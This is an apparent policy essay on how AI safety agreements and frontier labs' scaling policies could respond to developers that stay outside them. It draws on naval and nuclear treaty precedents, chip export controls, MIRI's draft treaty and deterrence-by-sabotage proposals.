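Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant yet. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

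Anthropic still has two duties to delay, and both concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress.

The first duty applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second duty applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case of its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

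Neither duty applies when an outsider causes the trouble. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot are all about to build highly capable models, and only Moonshot is careless. The duty of a leader does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the duty to match the others does not apply because Moonshot lacks a strong safety case. The duty of a leader may rarely apply in practice anyway, because Anthropic's closest competitor is usually another American company only slightly behind. The policy does not define a significant lead in months, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

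The company has added some checks. If it justifies going ahead largely by its model's low marginal risk, its board and an independent body of trustees must both approve the decision. The company must also explain how its models and precautions compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require a pause.

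Wider membership would also make some of Anthropic's recommended precautions easier to meet. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are outside any credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to guard against one another stealing their models.

In June 2026 the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. This resembles a duty that starts when others join, although an expectation is weaker than a promise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* describes the coordination the company wanted, in which laboratories could check that rivals had slowed down and that nobody was using the slowdown to secretly get ahead.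 OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has something closer to an escalator clause. It sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If another developer builds or releases a system above one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in the same field. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

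The clause has been controversial since OpenAI published it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the short form in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which leads with "we may adjust our requirements". The full conditions improve on that sentence, but it is easy to stay more protective than a rival that has no safeguards. Most of the constraint therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI would assess with the rival's system already in the world.

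The clause covers safeguards but does not mention OpenAI's separate duty to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Critical threshold became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It did not make these measures conditional on rivals doing the same. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework.

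OpenAI slowed down three weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, so a company can restrain itself without waiting for an outsider to do the same. However, K3 was far behind in cyberattacks, the capability that worried OpenAI, so OpenAI risked less than it would have if a foreign rival had been close.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate escalator clause, but it lets assessors consider other publicly available models when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may look at what those models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also accept its security against theft as adequate if that security matches what other developers apply to comparable models.

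Google compares its models' capabilities with those of rivals' models only for misuse risks, and its criteria for releasing a model that can automate AI research do not mention what rivals' models can do. This distinction is sensible because a criminal who can already use one dangerous model gains little from another, whereas a second developer that could lose control of its AI adds to the danger. In an earlier version of the framework, Google also warned that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The corresponding passage from April 2026 omits that warning and says only that some precautions will protect society effectively if all relevant organisations take them.

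The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators and accused these four of "moving the goalposts". The institute chose several reviewers who share its fears about advanced AI, so the grades may be stricter than another panel's. Anthropic describes the change in its own policy, so at least that finding does not depend on the reviewers' opinions.

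Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments, but many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause even if competitors did not. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any laboratory's promises. Anthropic is more candid about competition in the new text. But it replaced the old promise before the situation it feared had arisen, which gives other developers a reason to doubt how long the new conditions will last. Under a treaty, other members would normally have to agree to such a change.

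### The naval escalator clauses

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is a precedent for loosening members' limits in response to an outsider. It limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not these limits, so Article 21, an escalator clause, let any of the first three countries exceed its limits if new ships built by a country outside them materially affected its security. That country had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add a proportionate amount. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

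Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it in March, limiting each battleship to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. They also promised to tell one another in advance what they planned to build. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other signatory of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose.

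This affected the members unequally. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them because changing the design would have delayed the ships. The United States, which was building later, switched to 16-inch guns. A member of an AI agreement could be disadvantaged in the same way if it designed its next model for a limit that later rose.

The 1936 treaty also had a new escalator clause. If a non-member ordered or built a ship beyond the limits, members could exceed them as far as their security required, after notifying one another and consulting to keep any increase small. In February 1938 the three members asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. The members invoked the clause on 31 March, and on 30 June they agreed to raise the limit to 45,000 tons but kept the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain said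 it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 as long as other powers on the European continent did.

Japan had started building the *Yamato* in November 1937. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The members had underestimated it, and their new limit was still well below it.

The clauses kept the agreement among the remaining members from collapsing. Two limits changed, but the others stayed in force, along with the exchange of building plans, until war broke out in 1939. The clauses did not slow Japan, however, and the war came too soon to show whether the treaty could have survived several more increases. Battleships took years to build, so three months of consultation put the members at little disadvantage, whereas in AI three months would be more than half of a five-month lead.

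### France's nuclear test in 1960

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each declared its pause separately rather than by treaty, and France had made no such promise. On 13 February 1960 France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert, and it carried out three more tests by the end of April 1961.

None of the three powers responded by testing immediately. The United States had tested its first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so France's first did little to change the balance among them. An outsider's success can therefore alarm members without giving them a good reason to abandon restraint. A similar argument would apply to an AI agreement if the outsider's model were well behind the members' best.

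The Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. France belonged to NATO, so the Soviet government could plausibly argue that its opponents were learning from tests while it conducted none. But it had waited 18 months since the first French test and must have prepared its large series of tests in advance, so the French tests look more like a justification than the main cause. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

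An agreed escalator clause could have settled in advance whether a French test justified a response, and how large that response could be. Because the powers had made only informal declarations, each could ignore the French tests while it was convenient and cite them later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty later survived bigger provocations. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and both France and China continued testing in the atmosphere for years, but the three original members stayed in the treaty.

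### China and the INF Treaty

China's absence from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty contributed to the American withdrawal. In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China built many such missiles. In 2017 the head of US forces in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

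The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019, after giving six months' notice. Its formal reason was that Russia had deployed a prohibited cruise missile, but Trump and his officials also cited China's freedom to build such weapons. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a type of missile the treaty had banned.

China's absence from the INF Treaty probably made the United States less interested in saving it, but Russia was also cheating, so the case does not show that China's absence alone would have ended the treaty. Washington and Moscow had invited other countries to join in 2007, without success, and the treaty had no provision for a limited response to a non-member. The United States could not deploy even a few ground-launched missiles like China's in Asia without leaving the whole agreement. Russia might never have accepted an exception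 for Asia, but one could have preserved limits in Europe if Russia had also complied with them.

### A worked example with a closed model

Suppose four members agree to build no model above level 5 on some common scale, and to run safety tests on everything they build. An outsider then shows a level-6 model but keeps it on its own servers. The outsider needs a year to climb each further level, while members could climb one every six months if they raced.

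Suppose too that a member has a 1% chance of a serious accident when it trains a level-6 model with safety tests, and a 4% chance without them. Both figures double at level 7, and accidents are independent. These numbers are illustrative, and the table leaves out the risk from the outsider's own training, which exists whatever the members do.

| Members' response | Members' level after a year | Outsider's level after a year | Chance of an accident in members' training |
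|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cap at 5 | 5 | 7 | 0% |
| Void the agreement | 7 | 7 | 39% |
| Raise the cap to 6 and keep the tests | 6 | 7 | 4% |
| Allow deployment up to 6, but no new training | 5, or 6 for a member that already has such a model | 7 | 0% |

If the members void the agreement, they catch up within a year but take by far the largest risk, 39%. That figure assumes they drop the tests to race. If every member kept the tests voluntarily, the risk would still be 11%, because each would train models at both level 6 and level 7.

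Raising the cap by one step lets members come close to the outsider at a much lower risk. When the outsider reaches level 7, the cap can rise again, which would add a further 8% risk over the next stage. Members then follow the outsider but are never the first to build a more dangerous kind of model. They also give the outsider no stronger model to copy, which should slow it if it has relied on distillation.

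A deployment-only clause would help a member that had trained a level-6 model before the agreement began and kept it off the market. That member could then sell the model to compete with the outsider, without anyone training a new one. But the clause would reward developers for rushing to finish a powerful model before signing, and it would not help members without one. Members could reduce the problem by requiring the model's owner to offer the others access on fair terms.

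The choice depends on what members fear. If they mainly fear losing customers, allowing deployment may be enough. If the outsider's model gives it a research or defence advantage that members cannot match with existing models, raising the cap is more useful. Voiding the agreement makes sense only if its other duties have also become worthless, and one outsider's level-6 model would rarely make them so.

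A fixed step can also be too small. If the outsider jumped from level 5 to level 9, a cap of 6 would do little to reassure members. The naval limit of 45,000 tons would have had the same problem if its members had known the size of the *Yamato*. The clause could allow a further step after another round of consultation with a short deadline, but members would still have to justify each step separately.

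Members also need a reliable way to establish what the outsider has built. If Kimi K3's strong results in web design had triggered the clause, members might have loosened their limits on cyber capabilities for no reason. Each limit needs its own trigger, based on tests of the capability it restricts.

An outsider with a closed model can refuse to cooperate with testers. The naval powers correctly treated Japan's silence as a sign that it was building larger ships. AI start-ups have commercial reasons to exaggerate, so members should put little weight on an outsider's own benchmark scores. Members could instead ask independent testers to buy ordinary access to the model, although this would not reveal what it could do without its safeguards.

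### The same example with an open release

If the outsider publishes the weights of its level-6 model, members can test it without permission, including versions with the safeguards removed, so they can find out much sooner whether it has really passed the limit. They can also use it themselves, so they have less need to train level-6 models of their own.

The release therefore strengthens the case for loosening limits on deployment, but weakens it for limits on development. Attackers can already download a level-6 model, so a member that sells a well-guarded one gives them little extra help. The sale may help defenders a good deal, especially if the member's model is better suited to finding and repairing flaws. The clause could let members offer stored models to vetted defenders as soon as the outsider announces its plan to publish. In Moonshot's case, that would have given defenders more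 than a week before the weights were available.

Raising the cap on training would still add 4% to the risk in this example, because the published weights do not make a member's own training run safer. Voiding the agreement would do even less good, since members cannot remove the copies by building level-7 models. In addition to the misuse that had already become possible, there would be the risks of a race.

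An open release could put more pressure on the development cap than a closed breakthrough because other developers can build on the published model. Several outsiders might then reach level 7 instead of one. Members would need to watch all of them, but they should wait until one passes level 6 before raising the training limit further.

If members loosen deployment rules after an outsider's open release, the rules can stay loose because the model will remain available. A training cap raised in response to a closed model should return to its earlier level if the outsider joins the agreement or withdraws the model, though members will keep what they learned while the cap was higher. An outsider's open release should not automatically permit members to publish their own weights, since a member's smaller model could reach more people than the outsider's.

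### The case for an escalator

The strength of the case depends on the danger. In the earlier example, where restraint fails if even one developer holds out, a developer that holds back gives up a certain 7 for a chance of 20. It should therefore hold back only if the chance that all nine others will do so is above 35%.

Suppose an escalator clause releases members early, when a holdout has made each of them lose only 2 instead of 7. A developer that joins now gains 13 if everyone holds back and loses 2 if someone does not. It should join if the chance of full restraint, *p*, satisfies 13*p* > 2(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 13%. If the other nine decide independently, each needs to be about 80% likely to hold back, compared with 89% without the clause.

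The clause's benefit depends on members noticing the outsider's model quickly. If the outsider hides its model until each member has lost 6, the clause hardly helps, and joining is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 32%.

An escalator makes less sense when each developer's restraint reduces the danger separately. In Barrett's example, four members gain by holding back even though six developers stay outside. If an outsider's advance automatically released those four, they would lose a benefit that did not depend on the outsider. The risk of accidents during training often works this way. The outsider may have increased the danger, but four more developers racing beside it would increase it further. Limits meant to prevent misuse can therefore loosen more readily than limits meant to prevent loss of control, and Google's policy makes roughly this distinction.

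Supporters can also argue that the clause makes an outsider's lead less valuable, since members will soon be free to match it. This might deter a company that wants a long period of dominance, but probably not a start-up that wants a few months of fame before selling shares. The naval clauses did not deter Japan. Members should value the clause mainly for its effect on themselves.

### The case against, and some replies

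The main objection to a clause that loosens members' obligations is that it gives control of their limit to the least careful capable developer. Suppose members decide to stop at level 5, but an outsider ignores the danger and builds level 6. The members then follow. Anthropic uses almost the same argument to reject unconditional restraint. Both arguments are correct, because members with a clause may copy the outsider's mistakes, while members without one lose influence as the outsider leads.

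Keeping the safety tests reduces the added risk but does not remove it. In the worked example, members take a 4% risk that they would have avoided by staying at level 5. Before loosening their obligations, they should therefore have to show that remaining behind is itself dangerous, not just expensive. Amodei's plan leaves a good deal of room for loosening, because it ties the slowdown to the size of the American lead.

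Members may also misjudge who is ahead. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had opened a "missile gap", when the United States was ahead in long-range missiles. AI companies would have an even stronger incentive to believe that an outsider was ahead if this freed them to release a profitable model. The members that want to use the clause should therefore not decide whether its condition has been met.

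Loosening obligations when an outsider moves ahead could also lead some members to welcome its progress. A company that dislikes its own limits would have little reason to help bring the outsider into the agreement, and could even assist it through investment or a licence. When deciding whether to loosen obligations, members could disregard any model that one of them had knowingly helped to build. Indirect help would be much harder to deal with, since researchers change jobs and published methods are available to everyone.

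Finally, repeated small increases can add up to the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Members could require stronger safeguards at each new level and set an upper limit that they could exceed only by renegotiating, however far an outsider had advanced. This limit would bring back some of the fear of falling behind, so it would be credible only if members had another way to respond to the outsider.

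## Can members slow or stop an outsider that will not join?

Members can slow an outsider, mainly by keeping advanced chips from it. They probably can't stop a determined one without force, and they can't recall weights it has already published. The United States already uses several of the milder measures against Chinese developers, but it adopted them to protect its lead and its security. No restraint regime has yet tried to coerce anyone, so most of the evidence comes from the rivalry between the United States and China.

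### Guarding members' own models

Members can begin by making their models harder to copy. To distil a model, an outsider needs a very large number of its answers, so the owner can check who its customers are, look for unusual patterns of requests and close suspicious accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic added in October after reporting industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude. One prevents users from editing the earlier part of a conversation to extract more of the model's reasoning. Anthropic also separated its models from one another more strictly.

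Copiers respond to safeguards by hiding their activity better. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describe how major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A company that loses access to Claude can also switch to another American model, or to an open model already trained on Claude's answers. One member's safeguards therefore achieve little unless its closest competitors adopt similar ones.

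An outsider loses some speed immediately when members stop it from copying their work. It also becomes less dependent on them, so a later slowdown by members will affect it less. Members estimating the combined effect of both measures should therefore not add together the full effect each would have alone.

### Keeping outsiders' models off the market

A government can ban its companies from using an outsider's models, which deprives the outsider of customers and income. The United States had not done this to Chinese open models by late November 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that officials were considering procurement restrictions, regulatory pressure and security warnings instead of a general ban. In September a bill advanced in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances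 new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

In November the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, says officials wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the proposal was gaining support.

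The two House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. Another committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, rename it and build it into other products. They recommend building a competitive American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, and sharing information about threats.

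Their comparison is a good argument for acting early if the government intends to act at all. It is also a reason to expect a ban to work badly, because inspectors would struggle to find a renamed model. A ban would also miss the users who cause most concern, as Amodei argued in July. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies in the investigation used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. By contrast, the attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

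A ban could still reduce an outsider's income. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so published weights are no longer always free to use. But the committees also report that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Losing American customers would probably not slow such companies much.

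### Chip export controls

Chips are a better target because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2023 it extended the requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

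The US government has not applied these controls consistently. In January 2026 it loosened them for chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials had previously refused licences by default, but would now judge applications case by case if the exporter met strict conditions.

Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether they obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of rules, and some companies may have concluded that the older license requirement had lapsed too. The department confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the older requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced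 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Smuggling is harder to measure, but the House select committee on China alleges that sophisticated networks carry chips into the country, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

### Remote access to chips

A Chinese company can train on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power in a foreign data centre, which was legal until November 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials began to map this trade after Kimi K3 drew attention to it. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

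The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with an ultimate parent there. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there.

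The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one.

With 758 H100s, a developer could train a fairly capable model. Running at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, the chips could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations that went into DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than four years. The rule should therefore hinder companies that want to compete at the frontier much more than those training something like R1.

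Companies could rent just under the threshold in several unconnected data centres, though they could not easily combine these for one large training run. They could also hide who owns the customer. The rule depends partly on what an exporter knows, and an exporter that wants the sale has little reason to ask. The text may also change, since the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the responsible bureau had written the rule.

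*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November 2026, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The article's unnamed sources are close to Moonshot, which has an interest in the rule, and the company may not lose all its access. But the forecast is plausible, since Moonshot ran short of capacity within days of announcing K3.

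### How much delay chip controls could add

In the earlier formula, members who slow down alone delay the frontier by the length of their lead, unless their slowdown also slows the outsider. Chip controls can slow the outsider directly. Suppose members start *L* months ahead and move at a fraction *r* of their normal pace, while the outsider moves at a fraction *q* of its own. The gap closes by *q* − *r* months each month, so the outsider catches up after *L*/(*q* − *r*) months. By then, the members have given up *L*(1 − *r*)/(*q* − *r*) months of progress.

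The table shows this delay for a five-month lead.

| Outsider's pace | Members pause | Members move at a quarter of their pace | Members move at half their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.7 months | 7.5 months | 10 months |
| Half | 10 months | 15 months | No limit, since the outsider never catches up |

If controls halved the outsider's pace, members could pause completely for ten months before losing their lead. If they instead slowed to half speed, they could keep their lead indefinitely. A moderate slowdown and effective chip controls therefore work well together, which supports Amodei's wish to have both.

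A company that releases models half as often doesn't necessarily progress half as fast, because each release may be a bigger improvement. Moonshot is also only one company, and a Chinese competitor with more chips at home might overtake it. Finally, the controls delay the frontier only if the members also slow down, because American developers who continue at full speed will get further ahead.

### Sanctions and retaliation

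Members can also punish a particular company. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Treasury can go further by freezing a company's assets and cutting it off from American banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese developers could face sanctions if they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. By mid-November the government had taken no punitive action on those grounds.

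Zhipu is already on the Entity List, and its experience suggests that a listing alone does not stop a developer. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The House committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. That conclusion is fair, although the reported five-month gap is only slightly shorter.

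China has successfully retaliated against American restrictions. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on the Entity List. Ten days later China announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, each side suspended its measures. The American rule had been in force for six weeks. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the exchange, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the American suspension to last until 9 November 2026. Members considering sanctions against a large outsider therefore need to know which of their supplies it controls.

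### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for dealing with outsiders is a fifteen-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
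| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Prohibited above 10^23 operations |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

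These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, whose training used four times the prohibited level of computation. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, but two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the size limit could therefore train a small model quickly, but training a prohibited one would be impractical. Members would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities.

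Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to everyone else. They would also refuse to sell outsiders the equipment for making chips. The draft treats this equipment more cautiously than chips even among members, because a country could build factories and then leave the agreement. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too. The American rule of November 2026 is stricter than the draft on this point.

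The draft also covers published research, since a paper on cheaper training could help an outsider as much as a shipment of chips. Members would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as some research on chips and on how to train AI outside monitored facilities. They could not fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues compare this with the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. Members would still allow research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

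Scher and colleagues accept that members cannot stop people from using models already in circulation. The draft does not try to recall published weights, and relies on the limit of 10^23 operations to prevent major improvements to them. But users can do harm with much smaller changes. The House committees estimate that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in computing. Monitoring begins at 10^22 operations, which would cost about $7,000 if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, so a change of that kind would fall below the monitoring threshold.

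Article XII lets members take "protective actions" when they have credible evidence that a state or company, whether or not it has joined, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotaging the project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state must publicly explain its purpose and targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

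Two parts of this mechanism look weak. First, the draft presumes that anyone who trains beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an outsider could become a target for repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, which was nowhere near superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend low limits by arguing that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. That uncertainty justifies caution about training, but it is a poor basis for an airstrike. Second, the coalition's council reviews each action only afterwards and decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

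Membership is also hard to give up. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Article XII afterwards. These conditions prevent a member from using the agreement to build up its chips and then racing as an outsider, but they might also discourage a cautious government from joining.

The plan works only if both China and the United States join. They could then use it to deal with a third country, or with a company that has moved abroad. It offers little help with an outsider such as Moonshot while China remains outside. MIRI's *Summary* therefore proposes starting with smaller steps between the two countries, such as a promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

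### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that if one state came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to gain a monopoly. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

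A rival could begin by spying on the project and secretly damaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities and share enough information to prevent mistakes. They combine the threat of sabotage and attack with controls on chips and weights, meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

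Unlike MIRI's draft, the proposal can apply between the United States and China before either has agreed to anything, but its trigger is much less precise. Inspectors can count training operations, whereas rivals may disagree about when ordinary competition becomes a bid for dominance. This kind of deterrence would also do nothing to prevent an open release such as K3, because such a release is almost the opposite of a monopoly.

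Deterrence also requires sabotage to be fairly reliable. Suppose a government values a successful project at 100 and the project would cost 20. The government should go ahead unless its rival has at least an 80% chance of stopping it. If the government builds two sites that could each finish the project, and an attack on each has an independent 90% chance of success, the rival has an 81% chance of stopping both. With three sites, the chance of stopping them all falls to 73%, which is too low to deter the government, assuming the extra sites cost little.

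The rival could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening further punishment. If a failed project also brought losses of 100 from retaliation, a 40% chance of stopping it would be enough to deter the government. But the rival would have to be willing to carry out the larger threat, which brings both sides closer to an ordinary war.

### India and the nuclear suppliers

India is the clearest precedent for denying technology to an outsider. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which only states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear powers. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, although both countries opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

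Seven supplier countries, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began to meet in London the next year and published common export rules in 1978. France took part although it did not join the treaty until 1992, so the suppliers could cooperate with a country that the treaty had failed to attract. In 1992 the group agreed to sell nuclear technology to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if they let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities, which India refused to do.

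Denial considerably damaged India's nuclear power industry. Canada ended its cooperation, and Indian engineers had to develop the Canadian reactor design by themselves. In the 1980s the government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but when that year came it had less than 3,000. By 2008 a uranium shortage was keeping India's reactors at roughly half their capacity.

It did not stop the weapons programme. India carried out more tests in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power, and Pakistan, another outsider, followed within weeks. A weapons programme needs much less material than a power industry, so it can continue through shortages that severely damage the industry. The same may be true of AI. A company needs huge numbers of chips to serve millions of customers but fewer to train a single dangerous model, so chip controls might hurt its business before they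 reduce the danger.

India waited 24 years between its first and second rounds of nuclear tests, but its leaders had their own political and economic reasons to wait, so it is unclear how much of the delay the suppliers caused. The restrictions may have done more to stop countries with less scientific capacity, which could not replace what the suppliers withheld.

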